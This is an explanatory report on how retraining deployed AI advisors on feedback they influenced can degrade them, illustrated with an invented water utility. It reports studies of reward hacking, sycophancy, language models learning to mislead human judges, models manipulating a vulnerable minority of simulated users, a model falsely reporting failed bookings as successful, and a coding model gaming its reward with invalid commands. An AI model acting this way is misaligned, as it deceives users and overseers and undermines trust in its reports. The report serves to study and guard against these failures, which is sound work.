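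Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied two eye specialists in Seoul who marked signs of diabetic eye disease on 36 paired images, with and without an AI's marks to start from. The AI again made no significant difference to the time they took (p = 0.52), but they confirmed significantly more lesions with it (p = 0.0058). Most of the extra lesions were microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that doctors easily miss, so Kim and colleagues see the increase as a gain. They may be right, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the specialists caught lesions they would have missed or accepted false marks.

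### What repeated retraining does

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates what happens when developers retrain a model year after year on labels the model has influenced. Others had already described such feedback loops in software and policing, but this was one of the first attempts to measure the damage to a clinical model.

The simulation used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital and a model that predicted which patients would die. If the model wrongly predicted a death, the doctors could switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient then died, so the recorded outcome matched the false prediction. A model never updated after 1997 did worse than one retrained every year on clean labels, but better than one retrained on labels influenced in this way.

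This deterioration may not show up in the usual measure of quality, the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random one who survives. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it stays the same if the model starts to overestimate everyone's risk. In one test, the false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, started at 20% and kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC barely changed. The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors relied on their own judgement more often.

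Adam and colleagues also suggest a simple alarm that checks whether labels match the predictions more often after launch than before. At the invented company, agreement would rise from about 80% in a hidden trial to 90.4% once dispatchers saw the plans. The model is the same both times, so if the faults are similar too, showing dispatchers the plans must have caused the rise.

Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), examined what makes the problem worse, assuming the worst case in which every false alarm becomes a label. Frequent retraining did little extra harm when the developers kept all the old data, but considerably more when they used only the most recent data. The invented company uses the riskier design, because it retrains every month on only the previous month's faults. About 12% of its training labels are confirmed errors. If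 it had 3,000 sound records from before the advisor's launch and added 300 faults a month, confirmed errors would make up 432 of 6,600 labels after a year, or 6.5%.

Complex models deteriorated faster than simple ones because they could fit the false labels more closely. To clean the data afterwards, the researchers tried three methods of finding wrong labels on two datasets. On one dataset, none of the methods beat chance at finding the model's errors. On the other, the methods worked less well for the model's errors than for random ones. The model's errors are harder to find because a model makes the same error on all similar cases, so none stands out as a random error would.

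These simulations show that the damage is possible, but not how common it is. Real doctors overrule some false alarms, and most patients wrongly predicted to die don't die because of the prediction. Partial correction also helped more than one might expect. A model with a 20% false positive rate whose users corrected a random half of its errors deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose users corrected none.

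### Types of feedback loop

The influenced label was an opinion in the experiment with the conversation excerpts and an event, a death, in the intensive-care simulation. Researchers treat these as different kinds of loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) lists six types, most of them from earlier work by Pagan and colleagues. The examples here are from the invented company.

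| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which groups appear in the data | One district gets poor repairs, so its residents stop reporting faults |
| Individual | The person or thing itself | Repeated clamping weakens a pipe |
| Feature | A recorded input | Each visit raises the pipe's repair count, which the model uses |
| Model | Which labels enter the training or test data | A dispatcher accepts a wrong plan, and the log records it as right |
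| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | The advisor calls a pipe beyond saving, so nobody maintains it and it bursts |
| Adversarial | How people present themselves | Residents learn that the word "flood" brings a crew sooner |

Accepted errors belong mainly to the model loop, and the intensive-care deaths to the outcome loop. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. If a dispatcher accepts a wrong diagnosis, the crew may discover the real cause, but if a prediction brings about its own result, checking that result will only confirm the prediction.

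Outcome loops are a form of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the thing they are supposed to predict. The usual way to measure a model's error assumes that the data would be the same whether or not anyone used the model. Performative risk drops that assumption:

performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ is its error on one case, and D(θ) is the data that result when people act on its predictions. A model can have low performative risk and still cause harm. For example, if a model predicts that certain pipes will burst, and they burst because people stopped maintaining them in response, its measured error on those pipes is zero.

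*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) analyses where repeated retraining can lead. At one extreme, measured errors shrink to zero because the data come to match the predictions, and at the other, they grow without limit. The first outcome is harder to notice because the model will look excellent in every report.

### When good advice prevents what it predicted

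Retraining can also go wrong because people followed correct advice. Suppose that 60 of every 100 pipes with a certain pressure pattern would burst if nobody intervened. The advisor warns about all 100, and crews prevent 50 of the bursts, so the new records show only 10. A model retrained on these records will treat the pattern as a 10% risk and may stop warning about it, which would return the burst rate to 60%.

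Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one scenario, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care, and 5% of its correct alarms led doctors to save the patient. After one retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose alarms had changed nothing. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. The simulation also turned 1% of correct all-clears into deaths, to represent neglect of patients the model had called safe, so these figures may overstate the effect of averted deaths.

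One model can also spoil another model's training data. In a second scenario, doctors used warnings of kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of 1,074 deaths in the records, 404 were linked to such an injury. When half of the correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the training data for a later model that predicted death. That model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem when a hospital replaces a risk score that doctors already act on. The new score's percentages do not match the patients' real risks. Hospitals have no settled practice for handling this, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022). In the paper's example from Vanderbilt University Medical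 Center, readmissions seemed to be falling below the number that a model predicted, which could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to mark influenced labels by logging, for each choice, whether the dispatcher had already seen the advisor's plans. This takes almost no work if the company starts at launch, but it doesn't solve the problem. Vaid and colleagues tried marking in the data which patients had received treatment because of an alarm, and also tried dropping those patients. Neither fully restored the model's lost specificity.

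Dropping suspect cases worked better in the 2020 intensive-care simulation, where the best method was to discard every new case that the model had flagged as a likely death. This approach doesn't suit the dispatchers' log, because dropping every accepted plan would leave only 29 of the 300 monthly faults, and the advisor would have been wrong on about 24 of them. A model trained on those alone would learn from an unrepresentative sample of the work. Giving accepted plans less weight is a milder alternative.

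A second remedy is to use blind choices as labels, which the company can take from the random tenth of faults on which it measures reliance. Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions both before and after they see a prediction, but only for a fraction of patients, because doing it every time would disrupt their work. The cases have to be selected at random, because dispatchers would probably choose easy ones.

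The number of blind cases that the company needs depends on how precisely it wants to know the advisor's accuracy:

cases needed = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

The 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For an accuracy of about 80% and a margin of plus or minus 3 points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03², or about 680 cases. At 30 blind choices a month, the company would need almost two years to collect them. A margin of 5 points requires about 250 cases, or eight months. The company could also ask for blind choices on half of all faults for a while, which would produce 680 cases in under five months but add a lot of work.

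Blind choices are free of the advisor's direct influence, but they aren't always right. For example, dispatchers working alone might be right 70% of the time when each fault has two possible causes. An advisor that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, would agree with them only 62% of the time. To measure accuracy, the company still has to establish the right answer for each of the 680 cases.

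Independent re-judging is one way to do that. A second dispatcher studies the original fault report without seeing the advisor's plan or the colleague's choice, and a third settles disagreements. One extra judgement on each of 680 faults takes about 113 hours at ten minutes per fault. Re-judging can also correct the training data. In the example, about 13 of every 100 accepted plans are wrong, so the labels on accepted plans are the ones to check first. Extra reviewers add little protection if they see the advisor's suggestion, since a majority of five people didn't stop GPT-4's labels from spreading.

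Outcome labels are even better evidence, provided that the advice can't have changed the outcome. Restored pressure is a weak test of a diagnosis, because flushing the pipe while replacing a sound valve might have fixed the problem by accident. The state of the old valve is a better test, so the crew should record it before starting the repair. When a warning leads to a preventive repair, the company could have an inspector grade the joint first, to preserve evidence of whether the danger was real. Ignoring a random share of warnings would give cleaner data, but the company could justify that only where a burst would do very little harm.

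The last remedy is a test set of cases that the developers don't use to train or tune the model, labelled by people who hadn't seen its suggestions. Records from before the advisor's launch are an easy source if their labels are reliable, but they become outdated as the pipes and repair methods change. A hidden trial of the new version isn't enough if dispatchers still see the old version's plans, because the labels will favour the old version. The trial also doesn't reveal error amplification, which starts only when people act on the new version's proposals.

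The company should also replay several rounds of retraining before it trusts any of these remedies, because some that work at first fail after repeated updates. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods on fixed data, without updating the model.

With only 30 blind cases a month, the company should fill its test set before using any of them for training. A model can still improve when some of its training labels are wrong, but without a sound test set the company can't tell whether the model has improved.

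## When the model learns to be chosen instead of to be right

A sound test set doesn't change what the training rewards. If the reward is a dispatcher's choice or rating, training favours the options that dispatchers choose or rate highly.

Suppose that approval at the invented water company works like this:

approval = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × polish

Quality is how well a plan would work. Polish is everything else that makes it appealing, such as confident wording. Both run from 0 to 1.

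| Plan | Quality | Polish | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 |
| Polished | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69 |

The worse plan wins even though quality counts for more than twice as much as polish. Polish matters even more when the plans are about equally good. If they range from 0.75 to 0.80 in quality and from 0.2 to 0.9 in polish, quality can change approval by at most 0.035 and polish by at most 0.21. Polish is also easier to add than quality, because rewording a plan takes no knowledge of the pipe.

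Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward but worsens the result that the reward was meant to represent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses it in models trained with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. The reward depends on how many answers the checker accepts, whether they are right or wrong. The dispatchers' acceptance rate also counts good and bad repairs alike, so it can rise after an update even as good repairs become rarer.

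### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version four days later.

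The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but this was an early assessment, and the company published no test of their separate effect.

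Three kinds of check failed to stop the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. User approval had also helped train the model, so it was a poor check on the results of that training.

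OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said behaviour problems could now block a release even when the metrics looked good, and that hands-on testing would count for more. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and promised to announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

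### Whether people rate agreement higher

Later experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got affirmation were about 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and often described it as objective or fair.

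The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Either would push training in the same direction. More importantly, a personal conflict, unlike a dispatching decision, seldom has a checkable right answer. A dispatcher eventually learns whether the water came back, but only after rating the plan. If a dispatcher has written "probably the valve again" in the fault notes, an advisor that agrees may earn a better rating than one that correctly suspects the joint.

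### Varying the weight on approval

A live test at Meta gives cleaner evidence than the GPT-4o update, because the versions differed only in how much the training rewarded approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart from the user. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tested three weights for it on at least a million prompts each.

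| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

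Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, where 1 is perfect. But none of those versions had been trained to win hearts, and a measure that works very well on ordinary replies can stop working once a model is trained to score well on it. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

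Hearts are also very rare, so a 28% increase means only 28 more per 100,000 replies. That is a small gain in approval compared with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

### Errors that become harder to notice

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found an effect that is harder to spot than a repeated goodbye. They studied two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The training rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading task, they came from reward models built on people's evaluations. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

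The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training, with bonuses for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. The last two columns show how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
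|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The judges tried at least as hard as before, since programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The reading model had become better at defending wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and the programming model produced code that was hard to follow and often passed every test the judges wrote.

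Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, though more time or more expert judges might have reduced the effect.

Training can also teach a model to manipulate only a few users, which makes the problem harder to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with temptations such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It could recognise the 2% from cues in their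 background information.

That behaviour earns the highest reward because the model doesn't have to choose one style for everyone. It also barely shows up in averages. In the 2% setting, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave the same scores as before training.

In another setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure earned bad ratings. The researchers then had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false reports stopped, but the model began talking users out of booking. Adding general safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests.

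The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from ratings that reward bad advice, but not how often real people give such ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found similar trade-offs with simulated audiences. Training models to win sales raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

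As one safeguard, the invented company could keep dispatchers' names out of the advisor's input. The advisor would then be less likely to learn to sound especially confident for a dispatcher who always rewards confident wording. The district or shift may still reveal who is on duty, so the company should also compare plans and repair results dispatcher by dispatcher.

### Loopholes in coding tools

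A model can hack its reward without fooling anyone, because the way developers calculate the reward sometimes leaves a gap it can exploit. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Cursor's Composer model.

Cursor's model Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor excluded from the training data any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. Trying scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid command in effect scores 0 because the example is excluded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad results. If an invalid command also scored −1, trying would be better.

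The other gap was that part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

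Cursor's Tab model also gets 0 for doing nothing, but Cursor chose the point at which making no suggestion scores better than making one. The invented company would have a similar gap if it counted only completed repairs in training, because an advisor that always proposed sending an inspector would never get a bad result.

A measure can also reward the wrong thing while working as designed. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, programmers who accept 40 of 100 suggestions that are 10 characters long gain 400 characters, while those who accept 25 of 100 that are 60 characters long gain 1,500, despite the lower acceptance rate. GitHub therefore added other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code.

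An early version of its later training had the opposite fault, producing overlong suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Counting characters could encourage padding, although GitHub doesn't say that this was the cause.

### Whether real users expose gaming sooner

Cursor argues that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and complain when it doesn't work. Jackson and colleagues therefore compare each attempted hack to a bug report.

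The argument is convincing for faults that users soon run into. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and a programmer whose code doesn't run has good reason to object. The GPT-4o case partly supports the argument too. Earlier tests missed the problem, but it became clear within days of the full release. However, the users in the A/B test had liked the new version, and Cursor found the fall in Composer's edits through monitoring that someone had to set up and watch.

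The argument fails when the harm is late or hidden. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of delay in a task much like choosing from an option set. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and asked a chatbot about three products before choosing one or none. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Half of the 200 participants used a model trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account.

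| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people couldn't tell which chatbot was better. Afterwards the difference was obvious. Real users did expose the bad advice, but only once they had seen the result, and some results never reach the person who gives the rating:

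| Fault in a repair plan | When the dispatcher finds out | Whether ratings would discourage it |
|---|---|---|
| The part is out of stock | Within the hour | Yes |
| The clamp leaks after ten days | When a crew reports back | Only if the rating comes later |
| The repair takes ten years off the pipe's life | Probably never | No |
| The repair lowers pressure in a colleague's district | Only if the colleague mentions it | Rarely |

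### Better rewards

The most direct remedy is to reward results instead of approval. When that isn't possible, developers can reward options that people keep after choosing them. In a live comparison, Cursor's training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are small, but polish alone probably can't keep an edit in working code for long. Still, some bad code survives because nobody looks at it again.

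A reward based on results works only as well as the check that measures them. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing two simple tests, and it learned to produce code that fooled people. If the invented company rewarded repairs that needed no return visit within a month, the reward would favour repairs that last five weeks. It would also favour replacing sound valves, which is expensive but rarely leads to a return visit. The company should also count cost, and check a sample of repairs after a year.

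Delayed ratings keep the dispatcher's judgement but base it on better evidence. A rating given after the outcome depends much less than an immediate one on the person's forecast, which the AI can make too optimistic. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes with a language model because waiting for real ones is slow and can expose people to harm. The simulation can be wrong, but the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's ratings. The study covered simple purchases, and they expect complicated chains of events to need more elaborate simulations.

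The invented company doesn't need a simulation, because its sensors show after two weeks whether the pressure is back. It could ask dispatchers to rate a plan when they choose it and again after the sensor reading, and train on the second rating. About half of each month's faults would then miss the next retraining and be included in the one after. Dispatchers would also tend to mark down sensible plans that failed through bad luck, so the company should average the ratings over many similar faults.

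Using several rewards makes it harder for one flaw to dominate. But a weighted sum lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another, as happened when helpfulness fell in Meta's test. The GPT-4o update suggests that extra rewards can also weaken the influence of a good one. Han and colleagues propose giving a reply credit for hearts only if it is helpful enough. In the example with the two repair plans, a minimum quality of 0.7 would exclude the polished plan and let the plain one win. This is difficult because someone has to measure quality separately from approval, at least for a sample of plans.

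### Audits and limits on each update

Experts can audit the plans that win, since reward hacks score well by definition. GitHub has specialists in each programming language assess its completions. Such audits need more time and better evidence than the original deciders had. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model can be misled like anyone else. The invented company's auditors should therefore see the pressure records and the outcome, and have no time limit.

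Finding rare problems also requires large samples. If 2% of winning plans hide a serious flaw, a random audit of 30 has only a 45% chance of including one. The chance rises to 95% with 150 plans, which is half of a month's faults. The company could improve its odds by auditing plans that dispatchers rated highly but whose repairs went badly.

Software can help auditors decide where to look. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained the model behind its social chat characters through 15 versions. The team compares winning and losing replies on features such as length, formatting and emoji count. If winners have far more emojis, training will probably make the model use more of them. The team also discards pairs of replies that differ too much in length or emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to rely on those differences. For repair plans, the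 features could include word count and phrases such as "proven solution".

Developers can also limit how far one update moves the model, usually with the penalty for moving away from the old version:

adjusted reward = approval − β × distance from the old version

Distance measures how unlikely the old version was to produce such a plan, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the polished plan has a distance of 0.2, its score falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The plain plan, if it is typical of the old version, keeps its score of 0.62 and wins. But a truly better plan at the same distance would also lose 0.1, so a strong penalty slows real improvement too. Meta's test with hearts used this kind of penalty, but the repeated goodbyes still appeared.

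Nie and colleagues adopted a second limit after a failed update. In most successful updates, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's between 50% and 65% of the time. For version 12, this rate rose to 70.7% on conversations from real users, but engagement among people who used the characters was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. On conversations from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. The team now treats a large gap between the user and tester rates as a warning, and it keeps the rate below 65%, aiming for 60%. The next three versions did better, but the threshold comes from one failure, so other systems will need their own. In addition, Meta's goal was engagement, which is closer to approval than to a good outcome.

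The reward model also goes out of date. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of September's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. Guessing would give 50%. The invented company should therefore update its reward model with recent choices before each retraining.

Twelve monthly updates that each make the plans 5% longer leave them 80% longer after a year, even if every update stays within its limit. So the company should also compare each version with the one it first launched.

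Researchers are starting to predict reward hacking before training begins. *SimHack* (2026) introduces a simulator that estimates when detectable hacking will start under a given training plan. On data from 33 training plans, its predictions were more accurate than those based on five real training runs. The simulator also helped researchers choose training examples and their order, which delayed the start of hacking by 96.6%. Moving from easy examples to hard ones made hacking worse. A delay is useful if training can stop before the hacking starts, but the invented company's retraining has no planned end. The company would have to repeat the prediction for every update, and the method covers only hacking that someone knows how to detect.

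## Checking and releasing the retrained model

After months of using one version of the model, deciders know roughly where it fails, and they check its proposals there. Their decisions can get worse with a retrained version that is more accurate but fails elsewhere, because they keep checking where the old version failed and accept the new version's mistakes.

### When the errors move

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game in which online workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed,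 for example on blue squares.

Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it used to get right. The first group did better than workers whose Marvin never changed, while the second did worse because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

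This is early work with an abstract game, and the right answers were random so that nobody could become an expert. A dispatcher who knows the pipes might catch some new errors immediately. But the workers saw the result after every object, while a dispatcher may wait weeks to see one, so relearning could take longer at a real company.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

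compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. Suppose the invented water company tests both versions of its AI advisor on the same 1,000 faults:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

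The score is 700 / 800 = 0.875. Suppose also that dispatchers catch 80% of the errors they are used to but only 10% of the new ones:

- wrong plans accepted before the update = 200 × 0.20 = 40
- wrong plans accepted after it = 50 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.90 = 100

The new version makes 50 fewer errors, but 60 more get past the dispatchers. The dispatchers would have to learn to catch 70% of the new errors just to bring the number they miss back to 40. An update with this accuracy would help from the first day only if it introduced no more than 14 new errors, which corresponds to a score of about 0.98.

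A score of 0.875 is only slightly above the 0.85 that two versions with these accuracies would score if their errors were independent, and they can't score below 0.81. The company should compare the score with those figures as well as with 1.

*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) offers a version for advisors that rank cases or plans by a score. It is the share of pairs ordered correctly by the old model that the new model also orders correctly. It doesn't depend on the cut-off between "high risk" and "low risk".

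### Training against new errors

Ordinary training doesn't take into account what the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was always better, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the second model got wrong 60% of the cases the first had got right. Routine retraining may do less damage, because adding a month of new records is a much smaller change than going from 200 examples to 5,000.

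Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

With λ set to 2, an error on a fault that the old version got right counts three times as much as any other error. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but further increases led to larger losses. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model's confidence was unreliable.

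If the invented company counts a plan as "right" whenever the dispatcher accepted it, the penalty also protects every wrong plan that dispatchers accepted. The company should apply the penalty only to faults whose right answer comes from a blind choice that someone has checked, or from what the crew found.

### New errors in language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured new errors in five updates to small open language models on six sets of questions. The new versions got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions the old versions had answered correctly, giving compatibility scores from 0.97 to 0.45. In the worst case, on mathematics problems, overall accuracy still rose by 1.8 percentage points.

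Some of these losses were probably due to chance. On one large multiple-choice test, the old versions answered only 28% to 42% of the questions correctly, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses that the new versions wouldn't reliably repeat. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, the problem clearly isn't limited to the simple models of 2019.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would let software send risky cases back to the old version. No sign worked across all tasks and updates. Only one of three tests that sent back the riskiest 10% of cases showed a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points on a small set of programming problems. Sending a case back can undo an improvement as well as a new error.

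Reducing new errors during training looks more promising. *MUSCLE* (2024) trained a small add-on for each task, which cut new errors by 40% on multiple-choice questions and by 27% on summaries.

### A release procedure

The invented company could release each version in six stages:

| Stage | What the company does | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Runs both versions on the same past faults, grouped by risk | One group falls below its minimum |
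| Blind choices | Scores both versions against checked answers from dispatchers who saw no plans | Accuracy falls, or too many errors are new |
| Trial of the pair | Has dispatchers work with the new version on test faults | They accept more wrong plans than before |
| Notice | Shows dispatchers where the versions differ | Dispatchers can't tell where the new version is weaker |
| Staged release | Uses the new version on some shifts | More repairs fail |
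| Way back | Keeps the old version ready to run | – |

**Fixed tests.** A good average score can hide a serious failure. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes writing down a minimum for each type of risk and blocking any update that misses one. The company might require 95% accuracy on burst mains and reject any version that proposes cutting off a hospital. In the paper's small manual check with 25 prompts, Anthropic's Claude models stayed reliable on login and database code but were less consistent from version to version on strictly formatted output.

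Strict minimums cause false alarms when a group is small. If a version must be right on at least 95% of 50 past faults, it can make at most two errors. A version whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would fail this test 46% of the time. The company should use larger groups or treat a narrow miss as a reason to investigate.

The company should also repeat the tests when it has changed nothing itself, because a provider can alter a rented model without giving it a new version number. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests after changes to the prompts or source documents too. The company's log already records the model version for each decision, as *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends, so the company can trace a bad plan to a particular release.

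**Testing the person and model together.** Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that the performance of the person and the model together matters most, and that testing the model alone can't guarantee it. But a live trial would take the company nearly two months, because it would need about 280 faults with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 4% to 10%.

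It could get an answer sooner by using past faults on which the two versions disagree. Dispatchers might review a mix of 50 cases where the new version introduces an error and 50 where it corrects one, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The results would show how many new errors they catch and how many sound plans they reject out of habit. As with frequent planted errors, dispatchers could catch a smaller share of errors in real work than in the test.

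People tend to assume that an update helped, especially if their own feedback went into it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each of five rounds, the software switched to an agent that better matched the corrections, and most participants could compare the old and new agents and reject the new one. Some saw both agents on the board they had just corrected, while others saw them on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

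When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet people in the first group were more likely to feel that the comparison had shown how their feedback changed the agent. This was a toy task, and finding the board with the largest difference required knowing the true scores. Still, the result suggests that the company's release note should show a few faults where the two versions' plans differ most, including some where the new version does worse, instead of the faults that dispatchers complained about.

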